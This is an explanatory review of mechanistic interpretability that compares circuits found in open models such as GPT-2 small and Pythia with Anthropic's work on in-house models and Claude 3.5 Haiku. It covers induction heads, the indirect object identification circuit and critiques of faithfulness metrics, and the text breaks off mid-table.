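# Circuits Found in Small Open Models and in Developers' Production Models

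## What is a circuit, and what access does it take to find one?

A circuit is a set of parts inside a neural network that together carry out an identifiable computation. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a large collection of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network performs well on examples. Nobody writes these numbers by hand, and the finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply one by looking for the steps that lead from input to output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

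Some of the best-known circuits in language models come from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Others come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose developer, Anthropic, has not released its weights. Anthropic's researchers published those circuits in March 2025. Comparing the two bodies of work requires knowing what a researcher must do to a model to find a circuit, and who has the access to do it.

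### The parts of a transformer

Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds of entries long in a small model and can reach tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in:

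stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. An early layer can affect a later one only through what it adds to the stream.

Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Each head does two separable jobs. Its QK circuit (for "query" and "key") compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and gives each a weight, with the weights summing to one. Its OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form it writes the copy into the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses a head's output at position i as the sum of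 aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV over all positions j up to i, where xⱼ is the vector at position j, the weights aᵢⱼ come from the QK circuit and W_OV is a fixed matrix. In these two names, "circuit" refers only to matrices inside a single head, a narrower sense than the one defined above.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and writes to the stream in proportion to the result.

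After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum and multiplying by the matrix is linear, the logits are also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a head directly raised the score of "Rome". This calculation leaves out any effect the head has through later layers, and most interesting circuits run through several layers.

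### Components and features

The term "circuit" comes from research on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a property of the input that a person can recognise and that the network represents in its activity, such as a curve at a particular angle. Researchers studying language models later widened the definition to include circuits made up of whole components, meaning attention heads and MLP layers, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. One example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads together continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text.

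Components are convenient to study because the architecture defines them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and a researcher can test every one. But a single component often does several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. Language models have the same problem. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations capturing more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that attention heads also have mixed roles and that some representations seem to spread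 over several layers.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activity instead of its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored extra features in overlapping directions. Such features can interfere with one another, but this seldom happens if they rarely occur together, and a non-linear step can filter out the small errors that remain. A purely linear version of the network, which lacks that step, never stored the extra features.

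If real models store features this way, then neurons and heads are the wrong units, and the features have to come from somewhere else. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, obtained them by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of a one-layer language model. It rewrites each activity vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, each f measures how active that feature is, and training pushes most of the f's to zero. From 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike, they extracted 4,096 features that were mostly much easier to interpret. Later tools such as transcoders, on which Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku rest, carry the same idea further.

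A neuron can also acquire mixed meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues worked through the case of a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together. The model predicts better when the neuron fires for two of the features (a loss of about 0.7) than when it fires for one (about 0.8). The researchers left open whether features are the real parts of a network or a useful description of it. A circuit made of features also describes the model less directly than a circuit made of heads, because the second network reproduces the first only approximately.

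### Ablation and activation patching

Whatever its units, a proposed circuit is a claim about causes, so researchers test it by interfering with the model while it runs. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know which parts supply the location. The simplest test is ablation, in which the researcher replaces one component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checks whether "Rome" becomes less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), who give this example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that ablation is imprecise. The model's activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input, also encode that the sentence is in English and that it states where something is, and ablation may damage any of this information.

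Activation patching isolates the effect of one component. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of, say, one MLP layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites that layer's output with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the layer carries information about the landmark, because the two prompts differ in nothing else. Repeating this for every layer and head gives a first map of the circuit. Path patching, a finer variant, limits the change to the route between two components.

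Copying activity from an altered prompt into the original shows which parts of the model are necessary for the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction shows which parts are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can identify different parts. For example, if either of two heads can do a job alone, disrupting one of them changes nothing, so the test of necessity misses both. Patching also finds only the parts whose activity differs between the prompts. Swapping landmarks won't reveal the parts that prepare the model to name a city, because they do the same thing in both runs.

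### What each level of access permits

Ablation and patching both write new values into the middle of a computation, which customers of a commercial model cannot do. They send text through an application programming interface (API) and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of the tokens in the reply. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, know of no closed model that exposes its internal states, and they therefore rule out mechanistic interpretability on closed models. Outsiders can still check whether a model's text matches what a published circuit would predict, but this is weak evidence, because many mechanisms can produce the same text and because hidden instructions and filters may have shaped the reply. Companies also retire old models, and outsiders can then no longer repeat the test. Some APIs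 let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as a case. Fine-tuning changes the weights without showing them to the customer.

Reading and changing activations requires the weights, or at least the cooperation of whoever holds them. Anyone who downloads a model can record or overwrite every number in it. In principle, outsiders could do the same through what Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call "de facto white-box" access, in which an interface lets them run any analysis but prevents them from copying the parameters. The paper includes mechanistic interpretability among the methods this would allow. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States gives researchers remote access to the internal states of open models. With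 the leading closed models, external evaluators can often only query the model and examine its output, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Developers have reason to be cautious, because access to activations makes a model easier to reverse-engineer.

Weights describe only the finished network. A researcher also needs checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to find out when a circuit formed, and the training data to find out what it formed from. Few developers release both. Meta's Llama models come without their training code, whereas Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM come with code, data and checkpoints. Michaelov and colleagues therefore consider open weights sufficient for mechanistic interpretability only "sometimes". They add that several training runs from different random starting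 points support stronger conclusions, because a structure that appears in a single run may be an accident of that run.

The last level of access is the ability to train variants of a model. Elhage and colleagues used it in 2021 to train transformers with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers, so that they only had to explain the attention heads. Anyone with modest computing power can train models of that size, but in practice only the developer of a commercial model has the data, code and hardware to retrain it with one thing changed.

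*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access as a scale on which each stronger form brings an outsider closer to rebuilding the system from scratch. Access for studying circuits is harder to rank this way. Complete records of how a model was made don't let a researcher patch its activations without the weights. Someone with the weights of GPT-2 small can patch any activation but may still learn little about how the model's circuits arose.

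### Three kinds of model

| Kind of model | Definition | Examples | Who can patch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model | Up to a few billion parameters, with weights that anyone can download | GPT-2 small, Pythia, Gemma-2-2B | Anyone |
| In-house research model | A developer trained it for its own research and neither sells nor releases it | Anthropic's 18-layer model, "18L" | The developer's staff |
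| Production model | A developer offers it to customers, here with closed weights | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The developer's staff |

Unreleased research models need their own category, between small open models and production models. For example, the one-layer network of Bricken and colleagues has only 512 neurons and was not a product, so it doesn't belong with Claude. It doesn't belong with GPT-2 small either, because outsiders cannot download it to check the results. This middle category matters most for Anthropic's work, because Anthropic developed attribution graphs on 18L, another research model, before applying them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reader who assumes every Anthropic result is about Claude will credit Claude with circuits that nobody has shown in it.

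A researcher's employer doesn't show what access a study used, either. Six OpenAI researchers wrote *Zoom In*, which studied a public network from Google. In *Circuit Discovery*, Yao and Prakash (2024) describe two studies of language models. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research traced a circuit in GPT-2 small using weights that OpenAI had released. DeepMind staff looked for one in Chinchilla, and theirs was the only one of the three studies that depended on where the researchers worked, because DeepMind had never released the model. Chinchilla therefore counts as an in-house research model, despite its 70 billion parameters.

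For each circuit, we should compare the access its discoverers had with the access they needed. Doing this across all three kinds of model shows which findings, if any, required a developer's private access and which could have been made with downloaded weights.

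## Did induction heads come from open models?

Anthropic's researchers discovered induction heads, the attention heads that continue a sequence already present in the text, in small models the company had trained itself, not in open models. Elhage and colleagues first described them in December 2021, in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Three months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked their formation in 34 models, all of them Anthropic's own. Researchers later used open models to show how widespread induction heads are and to test how much these heads explain. Summaries of the field often group induction heads with the GPT-2 findings, which is an easy mistake because GPT-2 does contain them and some take part in its well-known circuit for completing names.

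### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has read "Mrs Dursley smiled when Mrs" and must predict the next token. For simplicity, treat every word as one token. The text has the form [A][B] … [A], where A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley", and an induction head makes B more likely to come next. It relies on another head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head, known as a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies what it finds there into the residual stream. The stream at "Dursley" now holds two pieces of information: this token is "Dursley", and the token before it was "Mrs".
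2. At the final "Mrs", the induction head's QK circuit computes a query from the current token and compares it with a key at every position so far. The keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at "Dursley" therefore encodes "Mrs", query and key match, and the induction head attends to "Dursley".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Dursley" to the final position, which raises the logit for "Dursley".

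Elhage and colleagues call the link in step 2 K-composition, because the later head's keys depend on an earlier head's output. Anthropic's attribution graphs don't show this step because they treat attention patterns as fixed. A one-layer model cannot do K-composition, because an attention score compares two positions, and without an earlier head nothing at "Dursley" records which word came before. One-layer models copy more crudely. In one, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied earlier tokens to places where such tokens are generally plausible, regardless of how the text had used them.

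Elhage and colleagues supported this account with two kinds of evidence. They ran a two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing English doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. They also examined the weights. If a matrix makes tokens raise their own scores, its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain directions) tend to be positive. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for both the matching matrix and the copying matrix. They did not regard this statistic as proof of copying, and they analyzed only one two-layer model in this much detail.

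### The sudden change during training

Olsson and colleagues proposed something much larger: that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning means that a model uses the text in its prompt to predict better, with no change to its weights. They measured it as

in-context learning score = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

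where the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A high score means that the model predicts much better once it has more text to draw on.

The models had between one and 40 layers. For this study, Anthropic trained small models with up to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without. It also studied six larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, that it used in other projects too. The researchers could not reverse-engineer induction heads from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they identified them by behaviour. They counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that token's logit.

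In every model with more than one layer, the score jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (1 to 3 billion in the small models), and then hardly changed. A score of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models with more than one layer became better at completing "The Dursleys" when it recurred and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

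This coincidence in timing was the first of six lines of evidence, which Olsson and colleagues graded by model size. The table gives their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and the last column shows where the evidence depended on checkpoints.

| Line of evidence | Small attention-only models | Large models | Checkpoints needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Yes |
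| A change of architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional | Yes |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | No evidence | Only to follow the effect over training |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | Not graded | Plausibility | No |
| The known mechanism should help in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | Not graded | No |
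| Small and large models look alike on the measurements | Not graded | Analogy | Yes, for most of them |

For the change of architecture, the researchers gave each head a learned number s between 0 and 1 and mixed neighbouring keys:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Mixed keys supply within a single layer what the previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models with mixed keys went through the sudden change that ordinary one-layer models never showed, and two-layer models with mixed keys went through it earlier than usual.

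The best evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning comes from ablations. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000, each removing a single head, and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models depended on induction heads. They considered the result only suggestive for models with MLP layers, because attention and MLP layers may produce in-context learning together. They ran no ablations on the six larger models. A larger model has more heads to remove, each test takes more compute, and they repeated every test at every checkpoint.

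For large models, the researchers offered examples instead. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the right words when the text moved between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category in an invented labelling task. The researchers picked these heads by hand, so the examples show that induction heads can do such things, but not how often they do.

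The paper notes a weakness in the timing evidence. Early in training, a model may learn a general ability to combine heads from different layers. Induction heads and several other mechanisms would then appear together, and the others might cause much of the improvement in in-context learning. Checkpoints alone can't show how much each mechanism contributes. Anthropic also had 200 checkpoints for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each large one, so the timing is least precise for the large models, which nobody had ablated.

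Even so, an outsider with GPT-2 could not have found the sudden change, because OpenAI released only the finished models.

### Confirmation in open models

Anthropic published the 2022 paper with comments from two outside researchers. Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural test to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, another open model family, and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described induction heads in two-layer attention-only models. His group replaced each head's attention with an idealised rule and measured how much of the head's contribution remained. The rule for the previous-token head preserved 99%. For the induction head, a simple match-and-attend rule preserved about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens as well as one raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of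 the head's contribution unexplained.

GPT-2 may also produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence there of one based on positions. In the example above, an earlier head would attend from the final "Mrs" to the first one and copy its position, and the induction head would then attend to the next position. Anthropic's models could not work this way because they do not add positional information to the residual stream. Finding induction heads in GPT-2 is therefore stronger evidence for the behaviour than for the circuit.

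Later work has found induction heads in more released models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports them in all eight of the small open models it examined. The highest-scoring head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, where a random head would score about 0.011. Ablating that head damaged copying, but in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, ablating the MLP in the same layer did more damage (2.16 against 1.41 on the paper's measure). *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes similar ablations in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

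### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly than Olsson and colleagues did. They mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model completes a new one. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", the right answer is "Lima", which literal copying cannot produce because the word is not in the prompt.

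In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues found another candidate mechanism in the open model GPT-J. Certain heads write a representation of the task, and adding up their outputs gives a "function vector". Inserting the vector for antonyms into a prompt without examples can make the model produce antonyms. Some but not all of these heads also passed the test for induction heads.

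Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head as a function-vector head, they first recorded its average output on prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the recorded output. The head's score was how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

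The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. But the scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. An experiment that ablates induction heads may therefore remove function-vector heads by accident. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this by ablating up to 20% of heads, ranked by one score, while sparing the top 2% on the other. They then tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

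In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the smallest Pythia model, ablating induction heads and ablating function-vector heads had similar effects. When Yin and Steinhardt switched to Anthropic's loss-based score, ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. They concluded that the choice of measure explained most of the disagreement with the earlier work.

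Yin and Steinhardt then used Pythia's public checkpoints to study how these heads form during training, as Anthropic had done with private checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens at Pythia's roughly 2.1 million tokens per step. This is within the range Olsson and colleagues gave for their small models. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had first scored high on induction, then their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads.

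The order of events could not show whether the first stage was necessary, so Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) by training two one-billion-parameter models from scratch with Pythia's published settings. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair, 31.7% of the total. That model's final accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded 80% on the induction test, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the model never underwent the sudden change.

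Few-shot learning still developed. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, the altered model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the altered model scored higher, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads also formed in it, which counts against the stepping-stone idea. The test is not decisive because training suppressed induction without eliminating it, the main comparison rests on one run of each model, and accuracy was low in both. Two further pairs of runs and a pair at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

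In the same experiment, when Şahin and colleagues computed the loss-based score only at positions that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. Much of what Olsson and colleagues measured as in-context learning in 2022 was therefore the ability to copy, which is what induction heads do by definition.

A broader definition of induction may account for some of what ordinary induction heads do not explain. Olsson and colleagues already allowed for heads that match similar items as well as identical ones. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified "concept" induction heads, which copy whole words or units of meaning and support tasks such as translating single words. When they ablated the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two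 Populations* (2026) divides the function-vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers". The cancellers have a suppressive role, so ablating all the function-vector heads at once may hide opposing effects.

Only part of the original claim still holds. Induction heads are common, and ablations in open models of up to 7 billion parameters show that they help predict later tokens. This is causal evidence at sizes where Anthropic had only correlations. But induction heads do not account for most few-shot learning in models above about a billion parameters.

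Their share also depends on how a model is built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained a standard model of 3 billion parameters and two variants. One variant began with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of them, and the other ran a shared block of layers twice. In all three models, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads mattered more for the loss-based score. But when the researchers ablated larger numbers of induction heads, both variants lost more than the standard model on both measures. Checkpoints of the model that grew show that ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

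## How was the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small found, and has it held up?

In November 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research published the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which they found by starting from GPT-2 small's output and tracing its causes backwards through the model. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which together pick out the person who receives something in a sentence about two people. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Later tests mostly support the roles that Redwood gave the main heads, but the list of 26 is incomplete, and the 87% faithfulness that Redwood reported depends heavily on how it is measured.

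### The task

After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". "John", the subject, appears twice and "Mary", the indirect object, appears once, so a model can solve the task by finding the name that occurs only once. Redwood measured performance as

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

The logit for "Mary" was higher than the logit for "John" by 3.56 on average, making "Mary" about 35 times as probable. "John" had the higher logit on only 0.7% of prompts. This measure ignores every possible next word except the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored GPT-2 small against the single correct token and reported 79.7% accuracy. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not how it predicts a name at all.

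The researchers built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, 100 first names and short lists of places and objects, and put the names in both orders. For comparison, they filled the same templates with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", where neither earlier name is the right answer. They chose the task largely because it looked easy to interpret, and they warned that it was probably unrepresentative of what language models do.

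### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of a head. It cannot separate a head that raises the logit of "Mary" directly from one that acts through other heads. Redwood introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head (the sender) on one later part of the model (the receiver):

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on the matching three-name prompt, and save every head's output from both runs.
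2. Run the IOI prompt again, giving the sender its output from the three-name prompt and holding every other head at its saved IOI output. The MLP layers recompute, so the change can reach the receiver through them or along the residual stream, but not through another head.
3. Save the receiver's input from this run.
4. Run the IOI prompt a last time with only that input replaced, let everything after it recompute, and see how far the logit difference falls.

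The researchers averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They first used the end of the residual stream as the receiver to find the heads that affect the logits directly. Three heads strongly raised the logit difference and two strongly lowered it. They then used the inputs of the three heads that raised it as receivers, found the heads that influenced those inputs, and continued back towards the start of the model.

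### From the repeated name to the answer

The search produced seven classes of heads. A label such as 9.6 gives the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
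| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry information about "John" to the last position and turn the name movers away from him |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower the name's logit |
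| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names mainly when the name movers are missing |

The model first detects the repeated name. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", while the induction heads use the output of the previous token heads to attend to the token after it. Induction heads normally copy the token they attend to, but here they mainly supply a position, and the researchers did not work out how.

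The S-inhibition heads then attend from the last position to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and write what they find into the queries of the name movers. Their output contains two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. Redwood separated the two by patching in outputs from prompts with different names or with the names in swapped positions. The results fit a simple sum with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

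logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed. T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed one. When only the position signal was reversed, the measured difference was −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher score even though the name signal was still correct.

The position signal comes from the earlier duplicate token and induction heads. When the researchers altered the positions encoded in these heads' output, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the names while keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

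With attention to "John" suppressed, the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" (0.59 on average) and copy the name. To test the copying, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

This account covers only attention heads. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore depends on MLP computation that Redwood did not explain.

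### Backup heads and negative heads

When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers repeated path patching on the damaged model and selected eight heads with a direct effect above 2%, a threshold they called arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, and the rest attend to "John" at least as much as to "Mary". Redwood guessed that the takeover comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

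Later studies of the same weights confirm the effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the name movers raises the direct contribution of head 10.6 from 0.07 to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stays near zero. Head 10.6 already attends to the indirect object in the intact model, with a weight of 0.29, but contributes little.

The backup heads account for only part of the compensation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to the two negative heads, which lower the logit of "Mary" less when the name movers are missing. Redwood had speculated that these heads keep the model from being too confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

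### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Redwood ran three tests on the whole circuit. In each, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name prompts. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at token positions where those heads have no role in the circuit. F is the average logit difference after these replacements.

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit does the task compared with the full model. F(model) was 3.56, and F(circuit) differed from it by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

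A circuit can pass this test and still lack important parts. If a model contains two mechanisms that can each do the job alone, either one is faithful by itself. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

| F(circuit without K) − F(model without K) |

should be small. There are far too many sets to try them all. The gap was small when Redwood removed random sets or whole classes, but an automatic search for the worst cases found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The researchers could not explain why these combinations mattered, so the circuit failed this test.

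A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each head, Redwood looked for a set K of other heads such that removing the head along with K gave a different result from removing K alone. All 26 heads passed, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

The researchers also tried a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but removing whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete. Someone comparing the two by faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete circuit.

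Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied stricter tests. They required that:

- the circuit and the model be equally likely to do better on a random prompt;
- the model's performance without the circuit be statistically independent of its normal performance;
- every connection in the circuit matter more than connections added at random.

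The IOI circuit failed all three tests. It had passed Redwood's minimality test but failed this one because Redwood tested heads and accepted any measurable effect, whereas Shi and colleagues tested individual connections against a random baseline. The only circuits that passed all three tests were two that researchers had written into a model by hand. Shi and colleagues describe the tests as deliberately stringent, and they found that the circuits discovered in trained models are still far from random collections of parts. Redwood's own completeness test had already cast doubt on the claim that the IOI circuit is an exact, self-contained mechanism, and these results add to that doubt.

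### How much does the 87% depend on the method?

Redwood had run into the problem in an early version of its tests, which replaced head outputs with their averages over the IOI prompts themselves. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the averages still carried the information that a name was repeated, and removing the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to have little effect. The researchers therefore switched to averaging over three-name prompts.

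Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the method systematically. They kept the circuit fixed and changed three choices:

- They cut individual connections between components instead of replacing a head's output for every later component. This raised the score.
- They replaced outputs with values from a single three-name prompt instead of an average over many. This lowered it.
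- They ignored the token positions that Redwood had specified for each head. This also lowered it.

The score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. The version closest to Redwood's hypothesis, which cuts connections and distinguishes between token positions, had a median well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

The circuit's score also depends on how the results are averaged. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 137.5%. Redwood used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

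They answered part of this criticism themselves by studying tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the true circuit is known. Whether one particular connection belonged to the circuit depended on the type of ablation. Replacing its signal with zeros destroyed information about token positions that the program needed, while replacing it with the signal from another input preserved that information. Automatic search methods recovered the circuit perfectly when the correct circuit was defined using the same type of ablation as the search. Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation partly determines the task. Averages over three-name prompts suit Redwood's question of how the model picks the right name when it is already going to output one. The 87% is a fair answer to that question, but it is not comparable with scores that other studies obtained differently.

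Their other finding, which is harder to answer, is that results varied widely between prompts even with the method fixed. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The percentages become very large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, which may explain the most extreme values but not such a wide middle range. Redwood's researchers suspected that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates. The average may be enough to explain why GPT-2 small usually succeeds, but it is a poor predictor of the result on any particular prompt.

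### A misleading direction in an MLP layer

According to the circuit, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the position signal to the name movers in layers 9 and 10. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched for the direction in the model's activity that carries it. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction v so that patching along it makes the model answer as if the two names had swapped places:

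patched activity = b + (v·a − v·b) v

Here b is the activity on the original prompt, a is the activity on the prompt with the names swapped, and v has length one. The part of the activity at right angles to v does not change.

The researchers tried this in two places after the S-inhibition heads. In the table, a reduction of 100% would leave the two names with equal logits on average, and a negative reduction means the patch widened the average gap in favor of the right name. The "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that has no effect on the next step of the computation. For the residual stream, the researchers approximated it as the part that has no effect on the name movers' queries.

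| Location of the patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
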